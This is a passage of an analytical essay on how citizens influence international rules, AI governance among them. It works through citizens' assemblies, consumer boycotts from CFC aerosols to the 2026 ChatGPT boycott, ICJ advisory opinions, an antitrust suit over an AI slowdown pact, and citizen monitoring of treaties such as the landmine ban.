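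Writing in the journal *Science* in 2020, the political scientist John Dryzek and colleagues proposed a global citizens' assembly on genome editing. The assembly does not appear to have met, but national juries have. About two dozen Australians met as a citizens' jury in 2021, and a British jury of people with personal experience of genetic conditions met in 2022. Most of the British jurors wanted the government to consider letting doctors edit embryos to prevent serious genetic disease. Three years later, Parliament had not changed the law.

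Transnational assemblies on AI are also still mostly plans. According to Democracy Without Borders, a coalition launched at the 2025 Paris summit hoped to involve 10,000 people from over 100 countries by the end of 2026, in samples that reflected each country's population. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (March 2026) described work on a position paper for a "citizens' track" in AI governance, with early suggestions for the UN Dialogue. In May 2026, European Alternatives, a civil society organisation, held a four-hour online assembly on AI for people from several countries. Members of the climate and food assembly had more than ten times as long.

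### Whether assemblies change anything

The evidence that participants change their minds is fairly strong. In 2019 researchers brought more than 500 American voters to Texas to discuss subjects such as immigration and health care over a long weekend. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals, while a comparison group that stayed at home changed much less. It is less clear that discussion causes the change. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied an Australian jury on a road through a rainforest and found that members' views shifted mostly while they were learning about the subject, before formal deliberation began. If this is typical, organisers might achieve much of the effect by giving people good information and time to think about it, and whoever chooses the information has a lot of influence.

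The wider public doesn't always agree with what a citizens' assembly recommends. In 2017, 64 per cent of voting members of an Irish citizens' assembly favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. A year later, 66 per cent of voters supported removing the constitutional ban. But Irish voters had overwhelmingly rejected an earlier convention's proposal to lower the minimum age for presidents. In the Canadian province of British Columbia, an assembly recommended a new voting system almost unanimously in 2004. The system won 58 per cent in a referendum, short of the required 60, and only 39 per cent when the province voted again in 2009.

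Governments have a mixed record too. In 2020 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported that authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in about three-quarters of the 55 cases for which it had data. But it had collected 289 cases, and officials may be more willing to supply data about their successes. Many of the cases were also local, and a city council can approve a cycle lane more easily than a government can accept limits on a strategic technology.

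President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on a French climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but he rejected three immediately and weakened others. In early 2021 the assembly's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. In a Belgian survey experiment, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere found that an assembly could reduce support for the political system if politicians did not adopt its recommendations.

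A transnational assembly has an additional problem because no single government is obliged to respond to it. Organisers could ask several governments to commit in advance to replying publicly by a set date. The countries that signed the September 2026 declaration on frontier AI would be natural candidates.

### Who sets the question and who is missing

Critics worry most about who frames the question. If members are asked how companies can develop advanced AI responsibly, they may never discuss whether companies should stop. Asking them how to prevent human extinction starts the discussion from a premise that many experts dispute. In 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, worked with Stanford University to consult more than 1,500 people in four countries about how AI chatbots should behave. Meta asked participants which principles they preferred, but not whether it should release chatbots at all.

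Organisers can reduce their influence over an assembly by letting supporters and opponents of a policy agree on the briefing material, and by letting members call their own witnesses. The German-speaking region of Belgium has gone further since 2019 by having a permanent council of 24 citizens, chosen by lot, pick the subjects for its assemblies. These measures don't remove the organisers' influence entirely, but elected politicians and pollsters also choose which questions to ask.

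The small number of participants is a separate problem. If half of a population supports a policy, a random sample of 40 people could easily show support anywhere from 35 to 65 per cent. A minority that makes up 5 per cent of the population has about a 13 per cent chance of having no member in that sample. Each of the 100 members of the 2021 global assembly represented nearly 80 million people, and most countries had no member.

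Defenders reply that an assembly is meant to show what people recommend after studying a subject, and why, not to measure public opinion. If ten separate assemblies reached similar conclusions, chance in selecting their members would be unlikely to explain the agreement. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes a similar option for AI, in which local partners would hold dialogues following a common plan and combine the findings. This would include more people, but any bias in the plan would affect every dialogue.

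The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that other citizens have no good reason to defer to an assembly merely because its members resemble them. They did not choose the members, cannot vote them out and may still disagree after hearing the same evidence. She thinks assemblies should instead help the public make up its own mind. Her objection applies to the binding assemblies on AI that groups such as Pull the Plug want. The Irish procedure avoids it because the assembly only advised, parliament debated its advice and voters made the final decision. There is no equivalent procedure for a global assembly, so each country would still have to ratify any treaty it proposed.

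## Consumer boycotts and court cases

People can stop buying a product or support a court case without waiting for officials to invite them, as they must with consultations and citizens' assemblies. A boycott puts pressure on companies, which may then drop their opposition to a treaty. A court can tell governments what existing law requires of them.

### From spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that propelled deodorant and hairspray from most American aerosol cans. They argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which screens out ultraviolet radiation. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

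Americans soon began switching to roll-ons, sticks and pump sprays. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that they cut their demand for aerosols by more than half. Industry counts of all aerosol cans filled suggest a smaller fall of about a quarter between 1973 and 1977, and the recession of those years may explain some of that decline.

In June 1975 Johnson Wax, which made furniture polish and insecticide, announced that it would remove CFCs from its American aerosols and advertised the change on its cans. Oregon passed the first state ban the same month. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had already petitioned for a national ban, but federal agencies waited for the National Academy of Sciences to assess the theory, which it broadly confirmed in September 1976. The government banned CFCs in most aerosols in March 1978. By then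 many manufacturers had switched to propellants such as butane, which cost less.

The ban gave American diplomats a measure they could ask other countries to adopt. Canada, Norway and Sweden had also restricted aerosols, and in the early 1980s this group proposed that all countries do the same, which would have cost its members almost nothing. The European Community, whose companies still sold CFC sprays, preferred a cap on production capacity that would have let its underused factories increase their output. The two sides could not agree, so the Vienna Convention of 1985 contained no limits on CFCs.

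Meanwhile, CFC use was rising again because of refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and electronics cleaning. Shoppers could do little about this, since nobody sold a refrigerator that worked as well without CFCs.

In 1980 American producers and users of CFCs formed an alliance to fight further rules. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1984 for failing to deal with the remaining uses of CFCs, and the settlement committed the agency to a timetable. American companies therefore expected new rules at home that foreign rivals might escape. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1986 the alliance came out in favour of international limits, and so did DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer. DuPont had researched substitutes in the 1970s and could expect to sell them at a higher price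 if a treaty restricted CFCs everywhere.

| Step | What buyers contributed | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in aerosol sales, 1974–77 | They changed products | The scientific warning; a recession |
| Johnson Wax drops CFCs, 1975 | They gave it a reason to advertise the change | Other propellants already existed |
| US ban, 1978 | They had already shrunk the market | The academy's report; the petition |
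| Industry accepts international limits, 1986 | Little directly | Expected American rules; Antarctic data; prospects for substitutes |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Little directly | Diplomacy; trade restrictions; estimates of skin cancer |

The boycott thus had most of its effect by 1978. Sunstein gives more weight to the American government's estimates that the benefits of cutting CFCs would far exceed the costs even if the United States acted alone. Western Europeans did not boycott aerosols on the same scale in the 1970s, and their governments resisted limits for longer, which suggests that consumers mattered. But European producers also had more to lose from an aerosol ban.

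In 1988 Friends of the Earth in Britain published lists of CFC-free sprays and prepared a boycott, and the largest manufacturers promised to stop using CFCs by the end of 1989. In 1990 the British government, which had been one of the more reluctant governments, hosted the conference where countries agreed to phase CFCs out. The scientific evidence had become much stronger by then, so the boycott threat deserves only part of the credit.

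### The Nestlé boycott and the code on infant formula

In the 1970s campaigners accused Nestlé, the Swiss food company, of persuading mothers in poor countries to replace breast milk with its powdered formula. Mothers without clean water mixed the powder with contaminated water, and those short of money often diluted it to make it last. Companies gave out free samples, and a mother who used them for long enough could stop producing milk.

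The British charity War on Want described these practices in *The Baby Killer* (1974). When Swiss activists published a translation titled "Nestlé Kills Babies", Nestlé sued them for libel. It won in 1976, but the judge fined the activists only a small sum and told the company to rethink its marketing. The trial drew far more attention to the accusation than the pamphlet had.

In July 1977 an American coalition launched a boycott of Nestlé. The company did not sell formula in the United States, so supporters stopped buying its coffee, tea and chocolate. Senator Edward Kennedy held a hearing in May 1978, at which a Nestlé executive called the campaign an attack on the free enterprise system. Kennedy then took the matter to the WHO. In October 1979 the WHO and the UN children's agency, UNICEF, brought together governments, companies and campaigners, who agreed that there should be an international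 code.

The WHO's assembly adopted the code in May 1981 by 118 votes to 1, with three abstentions. Under the code, companies should not advertise formula to the public, give mothers free samples or offer health workers inducements to promote it. The code is a recommendation, so it has legal force only where governments turn it into national law. The WHO's executive board had chosen this weaker form partly in the hope of a unanimous vote, but the United States voted against the code.

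Nestlé set up an outside commission to audit its marketing, chaired by the former US secretary of state Edmund Muskie. In January 1984 the company agreed to follow the code in developing countries, and the organisers suspended the boycott. They resumed it in 1988, accusing companies of still flooding hospitals with free formula.

Compliance with the code remains poor. In 2022 the WHO, UNICEF and a campaign network found that 144 of 194 countries had put at least some of the code into law, but only 32 had laws that closely matched it. The same year, the WHO and UNICEF published a survey of 8,500 parents and pregnant women in eight countries, in which more than half said formula companies had targeted them with marketing. Companies still gain by breaking the code because every mother who starts using formula buys it for months.

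Nobody has shown that the boycott greatly reduced Nestlé's sales, but that may not matter much. The sociologist Brayden King studied American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 and found that press coverage predicted a company's concessions better than the number of consumers who took part.

### Why a company might prefer a rule for everyone

Shoppers can boycott a product if they can recognise it and buy an alternative. A boycott is more likely to lead to an international rule if the company would rather accept a restriction that also applies to its rivals than face the boycott alone.

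A boycott too weak to make a company change its product can still turn the company into a supporter of regulation. Suppose making the product safer would cost the company $10 million a year, and it would lose another $30 million in business to a cheaper rival that made no change. If a boycott costs it $20 million, the company will put up with the boycott rather than lose $40 million by acting alone. But if a common rule forces the rival to change too, the company loses only $10 million, which is less than the boycott costs it. This assumes that the boycott would end once the rule was in place and that the rule would cover the rival.

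DuPont's position in 1986 was broadly similar, although the threat now came from American regulators instead of shoppers. Nestlé's case fits less well. Although a code would restrict rivals that had escaped the boycott, the industry as a whole fought to keep it weak.

### The ChatGPT boycott of 2026

In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's AI models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and lost its contract. Hours later OpenAI announced its own deal with the department, and users began urging one another to cancel ChatGPT, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that its contract contained the same limits.

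*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) presented estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as on the day before. The number of people using the app in the United States fell by 13 per cent that day and 5 per cent the next. By then it was only 2 per cent lower than a week earlier, so much of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip. Worldwide use rose by 3 per cent on the Monday. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, overtook ChatGPT in daily American downloads for the first time, though ChatGPT still had about 60 times as many mobile users. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) noted that the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear.

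The organisers, QuitGPT, gave larger numbers. They first said 1.5 million people had taken action, according to Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, and later said 2.5 million. That total included people who had only posted about the boycott, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Even if all 2.5 million had left, ChatGPT would have lost about 0.3 per cent of its more than 900 million weekly users. By June the organisers were counting 700,000 pledges to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). Most people use ChatGPT without paying, so OpenAI loses little revenue when one of them leaves.

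OpenAI made a concession within days. On 3 March, Altman said the company would amend the contract to explicitly bar surveillance of "U.S. persons" and acknowledged mistakes in its handling of the announcement, according to Open Magazine's *'QuitGPT'*. The timing suggests that public anger helped, though OpenAI also had reason to worry about its reputation with staff and business customers. The amendment did not protect people outside the United States, many of whom had joined the boycott, and it did not bind other companies.

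| Condition | Aerosols | Infant formula | Chatbots in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers can recognise what to avoid | Yes, especially once companies labelled CFC-free cans | Yes, through Nestlé's other brands | Yes for chatbots, often no for AI inside other products |
| They have an easy alternative | Roll-ons, pump sprays | Other coffee and chocolate | Rival chatbots, mostly from other AI developers |
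| The company gains from common rules | Yes, by 1986 | Partly | Disputed within the industry |

KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out that people can delete a chatbot in seconds but cannot easily avoid the AI built into search engines, email and banking. Businesses may also keep buying when consumers leave. During the boycott, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that weekly users of Codex, its tool for programmers, had more than tripled in about a month, to 1.6 million. TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026) reports that Cyrus Beschloss, head of the company Verb, argued that even people who call themselves anti-AI still use it.

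Whether switching products helps depends on what the boycotter wants. Someone who objects to a military contract can switch to a company that refused it, but moving a subscription from one leading developer to another achieves nothing for a person who wants all companies to slow down. By contrast, a shopper who replaced a spray deodorant with a roll-on in 1975 stopped releasing the CFCs in the spray.

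The Dutch writer Rutger Bregman defended the choice of a single target in a post quoted in *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*. He compared the campaign to the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 and 1956, which also targeted one company in one city. But Black residents made up about three-quarters of Montgomery's bus passengers, so the company could not ignore them. Ending segregation on the buses also took a lawsuit by four Black women, and the US Supreme Court upheld a ruling in their favour in November 1956.

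QuitGPT's next campaign, described in *Bleeding the Future*, has brought together more than 50 organisations to ask American politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, the fund that opposes strict AI rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the fund $25 million, according to Everything-PR. QuitGPT has not asked for an international agreement. A boycott aimed at international rules could name a proposal, such as compulsory testing before release, and continue until the boycotted company stopped lobbying against it and supported it publicly. Companies that already call for common standards would have less to lose by agreeing.

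### Reaching a court that hears only states

Citizens cannot sue at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. It decides disputes between states, and only if both have accepted its authority. It also gives advisory opinions, which answer legal questions from UN bodies. The UN General Assembly can ask about any legal question, while agencies such as the WHO can ask only about matters within their own field. Either can request an opinion by majority vote, so a campaign for a request can succeed even if the most powerful states object.

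Harold Evans, a retired magistrate in Christchurch, New Zealand, set out to use this procedure against nuclear weapons. In 1987 he wrote open letters to the prime ministers of Australia and New Zealand, asking them to seek an opinion on whether the weapons were legal. Neither took up the idea, so he wrote to dozens of other governments. Kate Dewes, a local peace campaigner, helped build support abroad. In 1992 international associations of doctors, lawyers and peace groups launched the World Court Project to find governments that would vote to request an opinion.

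The doctors knew the WHO well, and in May 1993 its assembly voted 73 to 40, with 10 abstentions, to ask whether using nuclear weapons would break international law. A group of developing countries proposed a broader question in the General Assembly that autumn but withdrew it after the United States, Britain and France objected strongly. They tried again in December 1994 and won 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions. The campaign also collected nearly four million signed declarations, most from Japan. Its lawyers argued that these were evidence of "the public conscience", which treaties on the laws of war mention as a source of protection for civilians and soldiers.

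The second request turned out to be essential. On 8 July 1996 the judges refused by 11 votes to 3 to answer the WHO, because the legality of a weapon was outside its field. They did answer the General Assembly:

- The threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the laws of war. The judges split 7 to 7, and the president's casting vote decided it.
- They could not say whether it would be lawful or unlawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.
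- They agreed unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and bring those negotiations to a conclusion.

Three of the seven dissenters voted no because they thought nuclear weapons were illegal in every circumstance. So ten of the 14 judges believed using them would be unlawful at least in general. But nuclear-armed states could point to the exception for self-defence, the situation their deterrence policies are supposed to cover.

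### The Pacific students and the climate opinion

In 2019, 27 law students at the Vanuatu campus of the University of the South Pacific formed a group to seek an ICJ opinion on climate change. They wrote to the leaders of Pacific island states, and Vanuatu's foreign minister, Ralph Regenvanu, took up the proposal. The students found a sponsor in the country where they were studying, whereas Evans had needed foreign governments because his own would not help, much as in the boomerang pattern.

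Vanuatu was already receptive. In 2018 Regenvanu had said the government was considering legal action against fossil fuel companies and the states that support them. Vanuatu might have gone to the ICJ without the students, but they brought it a specific plan and helped form youth groups that lobbied governments on other continents. Palau had called for a similar opinion in 2011, but the effort stalled.

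Vanuatu and 17 other states drafted the UN resolution asking the International Court of Justice what obligations states have under international law to address climate change. More than 130 governments had co-sponsored it by the time the General Assembly adopted it without a vote in March 2023. At the hearings in December 2024, 96 states and 11 international organisations addressed the judges, more than in any earlier case.

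In a unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025, the judges found that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate and to cooperate in doing so. This duty comes from customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow as a matter of obligation, so it also applies to countries outside the climate treaties. A state can break it by failing to regulate private companies, or by subsidising fossil fuels or licensing their extraction. It may then have to compensate an injured state that can show a sufficiently direct link between the conduct and the damage.

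### What an advisory opinion changes

An advisory opinion explains what the judges believe binding law already requires. The opinion itself does not bind anyone, including the body that asked for it, but other courts can adopt its reasoning. In 2019 the ICJ advised that Britain should give up the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean, and Britain dismissed the opinion as advisory. Two years later an international maritime tribunal relied on the opinion to treat the islands as belonging to Mauritius. Britain signed a treaty in 2025 to hand over sovereignty.

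The nuclear opinion has had less effect. In 1999 a Scottish judge directed a jury to acquit three women who had damaged equipment linked to Britain's nuclear submarines, after they argued that they were preventing a crime under international law. Scotland's highest criminal court rejected that reasoning in 2001. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate on disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the ICJ's authority in such cases, and in 2016 the judges dismissed the cases against all three because they found no legal dispute between the parties before the suits were filed. The British case was decided by another casting vote, after the judges split 8 to 8. Supporters of the 2017 nuclear ban treaty cited the duty to negotiate, but the nuclear-armed states stayed away from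 the treaty talks too.

It is too early to judge the effect of the ICJ's climate opinion. In January 2026 a Dutch court ruled in a case brought by Greenpeace that the Netherlands had done too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, from climate change. The court relied mainly on European human rights law but also referred to the opinion. Diplomacy has changed less. The November 2025 climate summit in Brazil ended without a plan to phase out fossil fuels, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the UN's main climate treaty. The customary duty the ICJ described would still apply to the United States, but other states cannot enforce it in court without American consent.

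Campaigners could ask the General Assembly to put a similar question about AI. The duty to prevent serious harm across borders is older than the climate treaties. If an American company's AI agent entered another government's database, that government might argue that the United States should have supervised the company better. The judges might agree, which would give campaigners everywhere an argument to use in their own countries. They might also answer that the law is too unsettled, or leave an exception for national security that governments would cite for decades, as happened with nuclear weapons.

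### The subscribers who sued over an AI slowdown

Consumers can also use the courts to challenge coordination. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their AI models. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain competition.

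Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for leading developers to slow down together. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and they do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

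The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between companies governed its safety.

The plaintiffs argue that subscribers were paying for future improvements as well as today's chatbot, so slowing those improvements without lowering the price overcharges them. If a court decided that an agreement made a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 less, ten million subscribers would lose $240 million in a year, and American antitrust law would triple the damages to $720 million. The plaintiffs concede that any slowdown has not yet shown up in products, which makes even a $2 loss hard to prove.

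They have a useful precedent in a 1978 US Supreme Court decision that struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the justices held that competitors cannot justify restraining competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. The companies can answer that they expressed similar opinions in public without making an agreement, and that the law protects rivals who jointly ask the government for regulation. In a separate suit by ChatGPT users, a federal judge in California dismissed an antitrust claim against Microsoft, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

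As of 3 October 2026, the companies had not answered the complaint, and the court had not allowed the four to represent other subscribers, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026). The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court had scheduled a first case conference for 23 December.

After even a weak case, companies' lawyers may advise them not to discuss a slowdown with rivals at all. That would make voluntary coordination harder but might increase the companies' interest in a law or treaty. A company is much safer legally if it slows down because a government orders it to than if it agrees to do so with its competitors. The CFC producers had this protection after 1987, when the Montreal Protocol set the limits and they could share the cost of testing substitutes for toxicity.

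## Collecting evidence and checking that governments keep their promises

Limits like those in the Montreal Protocol work only if somebody notices when a government or company exceeds them. Specialists do most of this checking, with satellites, laboratories and inspections. Non-specialists can add evidence that specialists lack, such as what happens inside a hospital ward or a factory, but they first have to get experts and officials to believe them.

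### How AIDS activists learned to argue with scientists

In the late 1980s, many Americans with AIDS could get a promising drug only by joining a clinical trial. Researchers wanted the patients to be as alike as possible, so that any difference in their health would come from the drug. They turned away people who had taken certain other medicines and sometimes threatened to expel participants who took anything without permission. Terry Sutton, who feared that an infection would blind him, could not join one trial because he had already tried another drug for it.

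*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how activists got researchers to relax such rules. The activists argued that strict trials were bad for science as well as for patients. Some trials could not recruit enough people, while in others desperate patients lied about what they were taking. Doctors would also learn more about the people they would actually treat if trials included a wider range of patients. Alvan Feinstein, a professor at Yale, had made a similar case for "pragmatic" trials in 1983, so the activists were joining an existing debate among scientists.

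They also had to learn the technical language. Mark Harrington, a scriptwriter who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he did not understand. The list grew into a 50-page glossary for members of the protest group ACT UP. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first lecture to researchers contained mistakes for which he would have punished a medical student. Richman later came to regard Harrington as an important contributor.

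AIDS activists drew influence from protest and from researchers' need for patients, as well as from their knowledge. More than 1,000 people demonstrated at the Food and Drug Administration in 1988, and as many at the National Institutes of Health in 1990. Researchers needed patients to enrol in trials and follow the rules, and activists could claim to speak for those patients. By the mid-1990s activists had full votes on the committees that oversaw publicly funded AIDS drug trials, and researchers had begun to admit a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines during a trial.

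The leading activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men. One woman who had worked with them said she had represented activists, not people with AIDS. As the leaders became experts, a gap opened between them and other members of the movement. Some came to favour the stricter trials they had once criticised, and colleagues accused them of being dazzled by science. These disputes contributed to splits in several cities.

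Epstein thought outsiders could influence medicine more easily than most other sciences. AI campaigners have less leverage than AIDS activists had, because AIDS researchers needed patients for their trials, whereas a company can train and test a model without the cooperation of the people it might harm.

### The baby teeth of St Louis

Families in St Louis, Missouri, supplied scientific evidence without having to become experts. In the 1950s, open-air nuclear tests scattered radioactive strontium-90, which fell with the rain, entered grass and passed through cows into milk. Strontium behaves chemically like calcium, so the body stores it in bones and teeth. The US government was already studying this in secret. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) reports that officials collected more than 1,500 human samples, many from dead children whose parents had not consented.

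In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed measuring strontium-90 in milk teeth, which children lose anyway. That December the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of St Louis scientists and other residents, began collecting them. Women made up just over half of its 185 founding members, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. Volunteers gave out forms through schools, churches, dentists and scout groups, and each child who sent a tooth received an "I Gave My Tooth to Science" button. By 1970 families had contributed about 300,000 teeth.

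Parents recorded when and where their child was born and whether the child was bottle-fed or breast-fed. The birth date was essential because teeth take up most of their strontium-90 late in pregnancy and in early infancy. A tooth that fell out in 1960 might show how much fallout had reached a baby in 1954. A single tooth was too small to test accurately, so chemists at Washington University removed decay and fillings and ground up similar teeth in groups. They then measured the strontium-90 and divided it by the amount of calcium so they could compare samples of different sizes.

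Louise Reiss, the doctor who ran the survey, published the first results in late 1961. Incisors from bottle-fed children born in the second half of 1951 contained 0.188 picocuries (a unit of radioactivity) of strontium-90 per gram of calcium. The figure was 0.588 for those born three years later, about three times as much. Later accounts mention increases of thirtyfold, fiftyfold and a hundredfold. These cover different years, and the ratio is very sensitive to the choice of baseline because the starting level was close to zero. The survey measured children's exposure to strontium-90 but not whether it made them ill.

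The survey's admirers credit it with helping to bring about the 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests. President Kennedy's science adviser discussed the results with him, and Eric Reiss, Louise's husband and also a doctor, testified to the Senate. Barry Commoner, a biologist who helped lead the committee, recalled that senators received letters from parents who "knew how to spell 'strontium 90'" and could explain why it was dangerous. His account fits the experiment in which politicians thought a writer understood more if the writer cited a study.

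The timing suggests that the tooth survey played a smaller role in the test ban. Kennedy was already seeking a ban before the uproar over children's health, according to the History News Network. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August 1963, and the Senate heard the tooth findings later that month, according to the Sharlot Hall Museum. Senators then approved the treaty by 80 to 19, so at least 15 supporters would have had to change sides to defeat it. The Missouri Encyclopedia says that the survey probably contributed to an earlier pause in American testing, but President Eisenhower announced that pause in August 1958, before tooth collection began.

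Alvarez and Mangano make the strongest claims for the survey, and Mangano's research group now owns about 100,000 of the teeth. The survey seems to have made fallout a personal matter for parents and strengthened support for a treaty that would probably have passed anyway.

The teeth also helped to show that the treaty worked. Average strontium-90 levels fell by half within four years, according to the History News Network. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that studies in several European countries also found sharp falls. People could trust these figures partly because, as Washington University in St. Louis' *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970* points out, the committee had never taken an official position on nuclear testing, although many of its members openly opposed it.

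### How Landmine Monitor watches a treaty

A ban on landmines is harder to check because mines are small enough to hide in any barracks. Members of the 1997 treaty report to the UN each year on their stocks and mined land. They can also question one another or vote to send a fact-finding mission, but the treaty has no permanent inspectors to verify the reports.

The ICBL, which had pressed for the treaty, set up Landmine Monitor in 1998 to fill this gap. Its researchers collect official reports, hospital records, news stories and information from mine-clearance teams and survivors. Editors compare the sources and publish the results each year. Human Rights Watch, Humanity & Inclusion and Mines Action Canada help lead the work, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the 27th edition.

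Landmine Monitor (2025) indicates how strong its evidence is. Its main findings state that Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine, but refer only to "increasing indications" that Ukraine has used them too, on an unclear scale. They also report Thailand's accusation against Cambodia and Cambodia's denial.

Early figures can change a great deal. In June 2026 the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2026) released preliminary figures for 2025 that included 745 people killed or injured in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria. By November the researchers had recorded 1,891 in Myanmar, while the figure for Syria had not changed. A journalist who quoted the June figures without the warning that research was still in progress would have wrongly named Syria as the worst affected country.

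Diplomats rely on the Monitor because no official body brings this information together for every country, including those outside the treaty. The researchers also present their findings where governments will hear them. In 2025, four of them presented that year's findings to reporters at the UN in Geneva (UNOG Newsroom, *UNIDIR Press conference*, 2025).

Landmine Monitor reports failures by states that joined the mine ban treaty, even though the campaigners who run it wanted the treaty and might be tempted to go easy on its members. It named Greece and Ukraine as breaking their promise to destroy their stocks, and listed nine members that had cleared no land in 2024 or had not reported on it. Publicity did not make them comply. Greece's deadline passed in 2008, but it began sending mines to Croatia for destruction only in 2024, and the work stopped the following year. The Monitor's researchers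 also have to rely on governments' own figures for stored mines, since nobody outside the army can count them.

### Inspection by the people

Someone inside the army could report that their government had broken a disarmament agreement. In 1958 Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, proposed "inspection by the people", in which citizens would report such violations to an international authority. Bansak (2012) quotes his reasoning that a large violation needs many people and "only one leak" would be enough to frustrate it.

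Lewis Bohn, an American researcher who had arrived at the same idea independently, wanted each member government to pass and publicise a law making it a crime to break the agreement or to hide a breach from the international agency. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested paying informants a million dollars. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, revived these proposals after the Cold War. In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) argued that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should make reporting breaches both a right and a duty. His term "societal verification" means checking compliance with the help of the whole community, not only technical experts.

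Melman's argument is stronger when more people know about a secret project. Suppose each of them has a 0.3 per cent chance of reporting it and decides independently. If 1,000 people know, the chance that at least one will report it is 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95 per cent. If only 20 know, the chance is about 6 per cent. A government can lower these figures by choosing loyal staff and telling each of them very little.

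How much a government must hide to cheat depends on the treaty. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, thought it extremely unlikely that either superpower could secretly build enough missiles to upset a balance of more than a thousand on each side. But a handful of people could evade a total ban by assembling three or four warheads small enough to fit in suitcases. Rotblat replied in effect that making nuclear weapons takes many specialists and complex facilities. His argument is persuasive for a new weapons programme, but less so for a government that secretly keeps a few of its existing warheads.

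People might also stay silent. In a 1958 poll that Rotblat cited, at least half of respondents in each of six countries said they would report secret weapons work, and scientists and engineers were more willing than others. Telling a pollster this is much easier than risking prison. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear programme to a British newspaper in 1986, served 18 years in prison. Israel had not joined the NPT, so no agreement gave him a claim to protection. Portnoy doubted that a legal duty to report would help much, because people who receive contradictory orders from their government usually do nothing.

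A reporting system also has to cope with mistakes and hoaxes, including false reports that a cheating government sends to overwhelm it. Suppose the agency receives 5,000 reports, of which five are genuine. If its first check passes four of the genuine reports and 2 per cent of the false ones, investigators will have about 104 cases, only four of them genuine. Portnoy found a hopeful precedent in the European Commission on Human Rights, which had dismissed about 95 per cent of more than 4,600 complaints without having to question the governments concerned.

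Measures against false reports can make retaliation more likely. Rotblat would have ignored anonymous reports, but a frightened worker may be willing to report only anonymously. Portnoy suggested that a rival government check reports against its own intelligence, which would make informants look like spies. An agency could instead verify an informant's identity and keep it secret, but informants would have to trust the agency completely.

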